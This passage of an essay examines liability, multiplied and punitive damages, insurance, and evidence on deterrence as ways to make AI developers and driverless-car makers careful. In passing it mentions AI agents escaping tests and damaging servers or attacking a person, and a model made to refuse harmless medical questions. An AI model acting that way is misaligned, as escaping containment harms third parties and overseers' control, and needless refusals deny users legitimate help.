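The right multiplier depends on the chance that the company will have to pay, which is hard to estimate. A fatal car crash on a public road leaves a body and a police report, so the right multiplier may be close to one. A hiring program's wrongful rejections may hardly ever be detected, which would call for a much larger multiplier. A multiplier also becomes too high if the chance of payment rises and courts don't lower it. Suppose better records raise that chance to 70%, but courts still award $12.5 million for a crash that does $5 million of harm. The company then expects to pay $8.75 million per crash, so it would spend $8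 million to prevent one, wasting the $3 million by which that spending exceeds the harm.

This justification for large awards differs from the one in *Benavides*, where the jury awarded punitive damages for misconduct. A company can owe multiplied damages because its victims find it hard to sue, even if everyone who works there is conscientious.

### Companies with too little to lose

Now suppose that courts can reach only $2 million of the company's assets, perhaps because its owners keep the rest in another company. Even if the company pays after every crash, the fix saves it at most $2 million a year, so it doesn't make the fix. Multiplied damages don't help, because the company can pay neither $5 million nor $12.5 million. With poor records, it expects to lose only $800,000.

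Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. Large companies can be judgment-proof too. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear plant whose owner could add another concrete shell around the reactor. The shell would matter only in a catastrophe, which would bankrupt the owner with or without it. Liability gives the owner a reason to prevent small and medium accidents, but little reason to make the largest ones less severe.

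One remedy is to make a richer party liable as well, if it can supervise the poorer one. A construction firm can supervise a small plumbing subcontractor, but a homeowner cannot really supervise a national pest-control company. Similarly, it might make sense to hold a hospital chain liable when it buys a diagnostic program from a start-up, but not a patient who uses a chatbot. Another remedy is to bar companies below a certain size from risky activities, although this also excludes careful small companies.

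Under compulsory insurance, a small company can take part if an insurer agrees to cover it. When insurance is optional, companies with few assets buy too little. Shavell describes someone with $20,000 who faces a 10% chance of owing $100,000. Full cover would cost him about $10,000, and four-fifths of that would go toward losses he could not have paid himself.

Whether insurance makes anyone safer depends on what the insurer can check. Suppose the driverless-car company must buy full cover and courts make its insurer pay for every crash. If the insurer can check whether the company has made the fix, it can charge $5 million a year less to a company that has, so the company makes it. If the insurer can't check, it charges the same either way and the company saves nothing. The insurer therefore needs records before a crash, just as the court needs them afterwards. Insurance also does not solve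 the problem of victims who cannot prove their case. If the insurer pays only 40% of the time because of this, the fix lowers the fair premium by only $2 million a year.

The threat of prison can deter an executive even when the company has too little money for damages to deter it. Suppose the executive who decides on the fix owns 5% of the company. If courts can collect at most $2 million and the company has a 40% chance of having to pay, skipping the fix gains the company $2.2 million a year, and her share is $110,000. If skipping it also gives her a 10% chance of a prison sentence that she would pay $2 million to avoid, her expected loss is $200,000, which exceeds her gain, so she makes the fix.

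Shavell lists criminal liability among the answers to the judgment-proof problem for this reason. But personal liability is hard to set at the right level. An executive who faces prison if a self-driving car kills someone, and who gets little credit for the people it saves, may refuse to release a car that is much safer than human drivers. This is another reason to reserve prison for executives who knew of a danger or deliberately avoided learning about it.

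Regulators can also require the fix directly. The company's assets then don't matter, but the regulator has to know that the fix exists and is worth its cost.

### Disasters no company could pay for

The judgment-proof problem is worst for the risks that most worry some AI researchers. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. The developer then has no financial reason to care whether the disaster could be worse, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains.

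In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages to charge developers in advance for disasters too large for them to pay for afterward. When an AI system does a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, the court would add an amount for the catastrophe that the same conduct risked. He says in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is to make developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

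Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A developer worth $10 billion would lose everything in the disaster, but its expected loss is only $1 million a year. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 million of harm. To make the developer take the disaster fully into account, a court would have to add about $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident.

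A developer that believes a court would award $1 billion has a reason to deal with the weakness before an accident happens. This incentive depends on that belief, and a judge or jury would need to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If experts disagree about whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, the extra damages could be $1 billion or $10 million.

A developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of disaster. In the example, a $20 million patch that stopped only the smaller accidents would save the developer about $100 million a year in expected damages. Everyone else would face the same risk of disaster as before and lose the warning that smaller accidents provide. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would give heavy weight to how closely the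 smaller harm is tied to the catastrophic risk. A developer might then owe large punitive damages if its agent escaped from a test and damaged another company's servers, but not if its chatbot gave someone a bad recipe. This would help, but courts would need technical evidence of the connection, which researchers have barely begun to produce.

Current American law would not allow most of this. As the post explains, it generally requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. In February 2026, Weil was also recommending strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). His proposal needs the insurance because a developer with $50 million cannot pay a $1 billion award either.

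Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly. He has a good case for ordinary accidents, where developers know more than regulators about what a precaution would cost, but his opponents have the better case for disasters that no one could pay for. A regulator can order developers to monitor dangerous tests without first convincing them that a jury would set the right damages for a global catastrophe.

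### Damages paid to the state

Shavell thinks that the amount an injurer pays should sometimes differ from the amount the victim receives, because the payment has to give the injurer a reason to be careful, while the compensation has to meet the victim's needs. His 2019 proposal for a future in which all cars drive themselves separates the two amounts completely.

Suppose two such cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. With no liability, each bears their own loss. Under ordinary strict liability, each pays the other $25,000, so each is still $25,000 worse off. The collision costs society $50,000, but neither owner bears more than half of that. Making the manufacturers strictly liable gives the same result, because they pass the cost on to their customers, who also receive compensation.

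Shavell proposes that each owner, or each manufacturer, pay the damages to the state instead. A would then bear his own $25,000 loss and pay $25,000 for B's, so he would face the full $50,000, as would B. In Shavell's example, spending another $1,000 on A's car would prevent $1,250 of expected harm. A would normally save only $625 of that, but under the new rule he would save all of it, so he would spend the money. He would also drive less, because he would take into account all the harm each extra mile risks. Victims would rely on their own insurance, which Shavell considers a cheaper way to compensate them than lawsuits.

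Shavell's argument covers only part of the problem, because his model assumes that every accident involves exactly two cars and that both suffer harm. When a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian suffers nearly all the harm, and ordinary strict liability already makes the company pay for it. Shavell accepts that his rule might have only a modest advantage in such cases.

He also assumes that the owners are strangers who decide separately. If a taxi company owned both cars, it would bear $50,000 of damage and then owe the state another $50,000. It would have reason to overspend on preventing collisions between its own cars, so the rule would need an exception for large fleets.

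The rule also gives both owners a reason to hide a collision, because together they would save $50,000. To prevent this, Shavell would require the systems that keep the cars' electronic records to report accidents. He doubts that the rule would work as well for activities that leave no such record, and most AI agents today probably leave none. The person who ran the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh would have been even less likely to report himself to a tax office than to identify himself to his victim.

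### Manufacturers that pay when nobody was careless

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, want the money to go to victims, partly because someone who will receive nothing has little reason to sue. They propose *manufacturer residual liability* for robots that a human operates or supervises:

- If only the operator was careless, the operator pays.
- If only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss.
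- If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

The last rule is meant to encourage research. Courts can tell whether a surgeon ignored a robot's alarm, but they can hardly tell whether its manufacturer should have invented a better robot. In the model, the expected harm is

(*wz*/*r*)*pL*,

where *w* is how much operators use the robot, *z* is how active potential victims are, *p* is a probability that depends on how careful both are, *L* is the loss and *r* is what the manufacturer spends on research and production. Doubling *r* halves the expected harm. A manufacturer that pays for every accident without a careless human will therefore minimise *r* + (*wz*/*r*)*pL*.

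If *wzpL* is 100, with money in millions of dollars, the manufacturer spends $10 million on safety, which leaves $10 million of expected harm, for a total cost of $20 million. Spending $5 million would leave $20 million of expected harm, and spending $20 million would leave $5 million, so either would raise the total to $25 million. If the manufacturer owed nothing for harm, it would have no reason to spend extra on safety.

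Operators who take due care owe nothing under this rule, so they might use the robots too much. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to deal with this by charging for use, for example by the mile or by the operation. Safer robots would carry lower charges, which would help drive dangerous ones out of the market. People who walk near the robots without using them pay no charge, so the rule doesn't limit how often they do so.

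The rule would also give manufacturers a reason to install black boxes and decision logs, because a manufacturer can escape payment by showing that the operator was careless. Guerra and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the manufacturer can collect such evidence much more easily than a victim can. But the manufacturer has less reason to record the robot's own mistakes, which might only help the victim bring another claim, so a law would still have to specify what the recorder must save.

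A more serious problem is that the manufacturer gains whenever the operator is careless. This hardly matters in the model, because the threat of liability makes operators take due care, but crash investigators have found that people stop paying attention to machines that rarely fail. George McGee was careless on Card Sound Road, so Tesla would not have been liable under residual liability, and the victims would still have needed an ordinary product liability claim. Used alone, the rule would give a manufacturer little reason to lock out a driver who keeps ignoring warnings, and it might even create more of Elish's moral crumple zones.

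Guerra and colleagues exclude robots that work with no human involvement. For those, their rule becomes strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence if the victim was careless. They note that no country has tried residual liability, so their predictions about it are theoretical.

### When sanctions make things worse

A heavier sanction gives a developer more reason to avoid getting caught. In the driverless-car example, suppose courts raise the damages from $5 million to $7 million, and the company responds by keeping fewer records. If the chance that it has to pay falls from 70% to 40%, the fix now saves it only $2.8 million instead of $3.5 million. The company stops making the fix despite the higher penalty.

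A firm liable only for negligence may also avoid researching safer designs because, as Shavell points out, its early research can become evidence that a safer design was possible. Strict liability weakens this motive, since the firm pays whether or not anyone can show that it had an alternative. But the motive returns if a jury can add punitive damages based on what the firm knew.

A separate penalty for missing or false records reduces both problems. If a company that cannot produce its crash data has to prove that its car was not defective, as the new European rules can require, it gains little by deleting the data. The penalty should exceed what the company could save by hiding the crash, and Cruise's fines may not have done so.

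Sanctions can also be too high or too unpredictable. When a firm cannot tell how much care a court will require, it may take more care than is worthwhile. Shavell compares this to doctors who order unnecessary tests. An AI developer might make its model refuse harmless medical questions, because patients can sue over bad advice but usually not over a refusal to give any.

The worst mistake would be to delay a system that is safer than what it replaces. Suppose that human drivers in a city do $10 million of harm a year and pay for half of it, because the rest is nobody's fault or nobody can prove who was at fault. Driverless cars would do only $6 million of harm, but their manufacturer would have to pay for all of it. Switching would prevent $4 million of harm a year but raise total liability costs from $5 million to $6 million, and that increase might be enough to keep people driving themselves.

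This is a real objection to imposing strict liability on driverless cars alone. Shavell notes that if human drivers pay only when they are at fault, they will drive too much. Strict liability for both kinds of car would remove the distortion, and human drivers in the example would then pay $10 million. Giving manufacturers immunity would also help driverless cars compete, but it would remove the manufacturers' reason to reduce the remaining $6 million.

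Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, described manufacturers' fear of liability as one of the greatest obstacles to deploying automated cars more quickly, and concluded that the fear was justified. Waymo has since put thousands of driverless cars on American streets, so the obstacle did not stop a company with Alphabet's money. A single large verdict might ruin a smaller company with an equally safe car, and insurers would have little data to set its premium.

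## Whether liability and punishment have made things safer

In the economic models, people take more care when they have to pay for the harm they cause. Researchers usually test this by finding a place where legislators reduced someone's liability and checking whether accidents increased. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021), a review of earlier reviews, covers seven areas of law, and the results are inconclusive in six of them. None of this research is about AI, and most of it concerns reductions in liability, whereas most proposals for AI would increase it. But some of the people and companies studied are in a similar position to an AI developer.

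### Road deaths under no-fault insurance

By 1975, sixteen American states had adopted *no-fault car insurance*. Under this system, people injured in a crash claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused it, and can sue the other driver only if their injuries pass a threshold. A careless driver is therefore less likely to owe anyone damages.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, estimated that no-fault laws, which limit lawsuits over car accidents, increased road deaths by about 6%. That would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year if no-fault applied to the whole United States. Their data covered road deaths across the states from 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, and insured people may also drive less carefully, so they isolated the effect of no-fault by comparing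 those states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits.

When they looked only at a four-year window around each change in the law, the estimated increase was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. They blame the smaller sample, which is reasonable. But a comparison over nearly thirty years also leaves more time for other things, such as enforcement of drink-driving laws, to change in some states and not others.

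Researchers disagree about whether no-fault car insurance increases fatal accidents. Of the eleven studies van Rooij and Brownlee count, six found that it did, by between 2% and 15%, and five found no effect. One of the five, Loughran's *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (2001), used data from 1967 to 1989 and found no increase in fatal accident rates in the sixteen no-fault states. Cohen and Dehejia object that earlier studies did not separate no-fault from compulsory insurance. But in 2008 Paul Heaton and Eric Helland looked at a wider range of accidents than earlier studies had, and they found no effect either.

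Canadian provinces that adopted no-fault restricted lawsuits to different degrees. Ghazal (2008), in *Three Essays on Insurance*, studied seven provinces, four of which had adopted no-fault, and found that it increased fatal accidents by about 5% overall. The increase was 6.3% in Quebec and Manitoba, where injured people cannot sue at all, and 4.1% in Saskatchewan, where they can sue over larger losses. Ontario, which also allows some lawsuits, had no significant change. The effect was largest where the law removed the most liability, as one would expect if liability deters. But only four provinces had adopted no-fault, so something else about Quebec and Manitoba could explain the pattern.

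A small effect on drivers therefore seems more likely than none, but the evidence is far from conclusive. Deterrence is also hard to detect among drivers, because someone who causes a fatal crash may well die in it, and insurance usually pays most of the damages even without a no-fault law. The staff of an AI company are seldom near the harm their product does, so liability might matter more to them.

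### Doctors and company directors

Many American states have capped the damages that injured patients can win for pain and suffering. If the fear of large awards makes doctors careful, these caps should have led to worse care. Van Rooij and Brownlee describe eight studies that looked for such an effect. Six found no link between the caps and the quality of care, and two found slight improvements in some outcomes after the caps came in.

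This doesn't show that doctors ignore liability, because a cap reduces how much a doctor has to pay but not the chance of having to pay, which was already low. Only 2–3% of patients injured by medical negligence make a claim, and only about half of those receive any money. So a doctor who negligently injures a patient has roughly a 1% to 1.5% chance of having to pay, compared with 40% for the driverless-car company that kept poor records.

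Criminologists have found that the likelihood of punishment matters more for deterrence than its severity. Some estimate that punishment begins to deter when its likelihood reaches 25% to 40%, depending on the crime. Nobody has shown that the same threshold applies to damages, but if a similar one does, changing the size of an award that 1% of victims receive would make little difference.

A laboratory experiment supports the same conclusion. Students played a game in which they could co-operate for everyone's benefit and sometimes claim damages from players who harmed them. Damages equal to the harm did not stop co-operation from breaking down over time. Co-operation held up better only when victims were very likely to get their damages or when the damages were three times the harm. Students playing for small sums are not much like companies, but the result supports both better records and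 multiplied damages.

The evidence is inconclusive except for company directors. Shareholders can sue directors who damage a company, and many companies buy insurance against these lawsuits. In seven studies, companies whose directors had this protection took more risks. For example, they were more likely to overpay when buying other companies or to have to correct their published earnings.

Of all the research, this comes closest to the people who decide when to release an AI model. However, directors planning something risky have good reason to buy more insurance, so the insurance may not have caused all the risk-taking. Also, shareholders can read a company's accounts and hire good lawyers, while someone harmed by an AI agent may not even know who ran it.

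Researchers who interviewed the insurers found that the insurers did not monitor the companies they covered. This weakens the case for proposals that rely on insurers to keep AI developers careful. Insurers might do more if regulators gave them access to a developer's test results.

### Aircraft that outlived their makers' liability

American manufacturers of small aircraft faced so many lawsuits in the 1980s that some stopped production. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against a manufacturer once an aircraft was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 to see what changed, adjusting for each aircraft's age, model and year of manufacture.

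They found that an aircraft's chance of having an accident in a given year fell by about 11% when its manufacturer stopped being liable. The figure was almost the same for aircraft that turned 18 after the law had passed. When they set the law's start date to 1987 as a test, the effect disappeared, so the fall was probably not just an effect of reaching that age. Their published version puts the fall at about 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

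Accidents became less likely when manufacturers faced less liability. Helland and Tabarrok's explanation is that pilots and owners who could no longer sue took more care. Pilots flew these aircraft much less at night, for example, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Some owners stopped flying them. The share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5%, which could account for nearly half of the fall in accidents without anyone flying more carefully.

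The manufacturers in this study had built the aircraft at least 18 years earlier and could hardly change the design afterwards. Helland and Tabarrok chose the case because this let them study customers separately from manufacturers. The study is therefore not evidence that liability fails to make manufacturers careful.

The finding matters for AI mainly when a customer controls much of the risk. If a developer always paid for the harm its agents did, a logistics firm might be less careful about what it let an agent book, which is an argument for making the firm liable too. The argument doesn't apply to a pedestrian, who can't do much about how a driverless car's software works.

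Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that liability made flying more dangerous. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews say this reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%, leaving people to fly older ones. They estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also encouraged people to build their own aircraft, which crash more often.

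The estimate depends on the assumption that liability caused the collapse in sales, but the deep recession and very high interest rates of the early 1980s could also have reduced sales. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would apply to driverless cars if they were safer than the drivers they replaced. It applies less clearly to frontier AI models, the most capable ones, because a new model may bring dangers that its predecessor was too weak to pose.

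### Research spending and medical implants

Liability might also affect which products companies invent. In a 1993 study of large American manufacturers in the 1980s, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that firms with higher liability costs generally spent more of their revenue on research. They estimated that liability raised research spending by about 15% at the average firm but reduced it where liability costs were very high.

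This suggests, but cannot establish, that companies respond to moderate liability by trying to design safer products. The comparison is between different firms at roughly the same time, and firms that do a lot of research may instead be making newer and riskier products, which cost more to insure.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes a case with a clearer cause. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Alarmed, suppliers of similar materials stopped selling to companies that made other implants, such as heart valves.

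Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. Excluding jaw and breast implants, which had also led to many lawsuits, they found that implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. Patenting held up better among foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered over the following years.

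The main weakness is that patents do not measure safety. Some of the missing implants would have helped patients, and others might have injured them. Galasso and Luo put the possible cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they do not subtract the value of injuries avoided.

They suggest that something similar could happen with AI, and this seems right. A frontier developer sells the same model to thousands of businesses, many of them too small to pay large damages. If victims could always sue the developer instead, it might refuse to serve hospitals or charge them much more. But an AI developer can monitor how customers use its model and cut them off, whereas DuPont had little say in what happened to its general-purpose plastic after selling it. The developer therefore has a weaker claim to the protection Congress gave DuPont.

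In a later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo studied lawsuits against leading makers of medical devices. Both the companies that patients sued and their competitors introduced fewer new products of the same kind. But they did not patent less, and the lawsuits appeared to lead them to develop safer devices.

This is some of the best evidence that liability improves products, although companies facing many lawsuits may also face pressure from doctors and regulators. Galasso and Luo also found that the amount of public information about injuries substantially affected how likely patients were to sue. Records and sanctions seem to depend on each other in practice, as well as in the economic models.

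### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that became safer by learning from mistakes instead of punishing people for them. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's pilots.

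In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The FAA agrees not to fine pilots or suspend their licences for an accidental violation if they reported it within ten days and have had no recent violations. Crimes and accidents are not covered.

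Safety specialists call this approach *just culture*. It protects people from punishment for honest mistakes but allows punishment for recklessness and deliberate rule-breaking, which people could have avoided by choosing differently. To tell the difference, investigators can ask whether another person with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation. A controller who misheard a call sign would usually pass this test, but one who was watching a film would not.

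The most striking evidence that such protection encourages reporting comes from Denmark, where a 2001 law protected air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection may not explain the whole increase. The figures also don't show whether controllers made fewer mistakes.

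The effect of confidential reporting on safety is much harder to measure. The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the industry and government team that led the safety effort. Airlines were sharing more reports and flight data during those years, but they were also installing better systems to warn pilots about high ground and other aircraft. Since all the airlines changed at about the same time, there is no group without confidential reporting to compare them with.

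Reports also have no effect unless someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, D.C., killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA already had data showing 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in a little over three years.

Aviation also relies on liability, and the airline still has to compensate the family when a pilot who made an honest mistake keeps her licence. Under the treaty that covers most international flights, an airline owes up to about $200,000 for a passenger's death or injury even if nobody was careless. Above that amount, it avoids liability for the excess only by showing that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame.

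That combination would suit AI companies. Employees could report a dangerous test without fear of dismissal, while their company remained liable for the harm. Keeping the reports anonymous would be harder than in aviation, because there are thousands of airliners but only a handful of frontier developers. A report about an agent escaping from a particular kind of test might identify the company.

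Confidentiality would not have been enough to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. As with United's warning in 1974, some people at OpenAI already had the information, but it did not reach the colleagues who needed it.

### What Waymo's insurance claims can measure

Of all AI systems, driverless taxis come closest to having a long accident record. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared insurance claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 25.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco. The human figures came from 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles, adjusted for where the cars were.

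| Type of claim | Claims expected from human drivers over 25.3 million miles | Claims against Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% fewer |
| Injury | 26 | 2 | 92% fewer |

The difference was nearly as large between Waymo and people driving recent cars with modern safety features. With only two injury claims, chance could have affected the result a good deal. A rough calculation puts the true reduction between about 72% and 99%, which is large even at the lower end. Employees of Waymo and of a company that does business with it wrote the study, but insurance claims are harder to play down than a company's own crash reports, because the injured person makes them.

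Claims are also a useful measure because they include minor collisions that nobody reports to the police and give some indication of fault. A driver who runs into the back of a stationary Waymo, for example, has little basis for a claim against Waymo.

But claims leave out danger that has not yet hurt anyone. When Waymo's cars drove past school buses with their stop arms out, no child was hit and there was nothing to claim. A company could have an excellent claims record and still have a fault that will eventually kill someone. Injury claims can also take years to settle, and both of those against Waymo were still open.

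Waymo's own crash data cover more driving, 127 million miles to September 2025. The company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than it would expect from human drivers in the same cities. But 127 million miles is still too little driving to compare deaths. At the US average of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, only one or two would be expected over that distance.

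Waymo's figures show that a company can run driverless cars safely while being liable for them, which counts against the claim that liability makes the technology impossible. They don't show whether liability made Waymo careful, because the company has been liable for its cars from the start and has also faced regulators, reporters and passengers who could choose another taxi.

### Carmakers that offered to pay

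Some carmakers have accepted liability before any court required it. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. In 2022 Mercedes-Benz began selling in Germany a system that let drivers look away from the road in slow motorway traffic, and said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused when drivers used it properly. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer BYD promised to pay for damage its cars did while parking themselves.

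These promises solve part of the many-hands problem, because the customer knows in advance who will pay. But they are poor evidence that liability improves safety. Volvo made its promise before it had such a car to sell, and the other two companies chose slow, limited tasks in which serious accidents are unlikely. A manufacturer that already trusts its system risks less by offering to pay, so the system's safety may be a cause of the promise rather than a result of it.

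Customers can still learn something from whether a company offers to take responsibility. If a company advertises that its system drives better than a human but insists that the human is responsible, it may have less confidence in the system than it claims.

AI developers have begun to make similar promises, but mostly about copyright. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered to defend many of their business customers if someone sues over material a model produced. Microsoft's promise applies only if customers leave its safety filters on, which gives them a reason to do so. A developer could offer, on the same terms, to pay for damage its agents do.

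### Companies after a punishment

The best-known cases don't show whether companies become safer after being punished. Uber improved its test cars after the death in Tempe, but prosecutors never charged the company, and it was also under pressure from regulators and bad publicity. Cruise paid fines, but it also lost its permits and then its funding, so too few of its taxis remained to tell whether they had become safer.

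Boeing's case is also hard to interpret. In January 2024, two days before its three-year agreement with prosecutors was due to end, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The agreement had not fixed everything at Boeing, but nobody knows how many other faults the company would have missed without it.

A single company's accident count is also a poor guide to whether a penalty made it safer. A company that averages ten serious crashes a year will have seven or fewer in more than one year out of five by chance alone, so a fall to seven in the year after a large fine may not mean that anything changed. Authorities also tend to punish companies after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably be better even without the punishment.

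Researchers would need many similar companies, some of which escaped punishment for reasons unrelated to their safety, to isolate the effect of a fine. Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on corporate crime in general and found little evidence that punishment worked well by itself, but stronger results where regulators combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties. This is consistent with what happened after the crashes, when companies faced several kinds of pressure at once, but it doesn't show which kinds Uber or Cruise responded to.

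### Which findings apply to AI developers

| Finding | Does it apply to frontier AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Liability may make drivers slightly more careful | Hardly. Drivers risk their own lives and make decisions alone |
| Larger awards do little when few victims claim | Yes. People harmed by an AI system may not know that it was involved or who ran it |
| Directors take more risks when insurance protects them | Probably, though the evidence concerns losses to shareholders |
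| Customers take more care when they cannot sue the manufacturer | Only for businesses that control how they use an agent, and not for bystanders |
| Suppliers may abandon risky industries when they fear lawsuits | Yes, especially for developers that sell one model to many small companies |
| Protecting honest mistakes produces more reports | Yes for employees, if the reports reach people who can act on them |
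| Waymo has few claims per mile | No. It is evidence about one company's cars on mapped city streets |

Better evidence about AI developers will be hard to get. The research on no-fault insurance compared states with different laws, but a developer usually sells the same model in every state. If California's rules make a developer more careful, people in Texas benefit too, so comparing the two states would not reveal the effect. Most AI agents also have no equivalent of miles driven, so nobody can work out how often they do harm.

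If all developers had to report serious incidents and how many tasks their agents carried out, researchers could start by comparing developers before and after a change in the law. This comparison might eventually show whether liability reduces ordinary break-ins and errors. It would not show whether liability prevents a disaster large enough to bankrupt a developer, because every study here depends on accidents that happen often enough to count.
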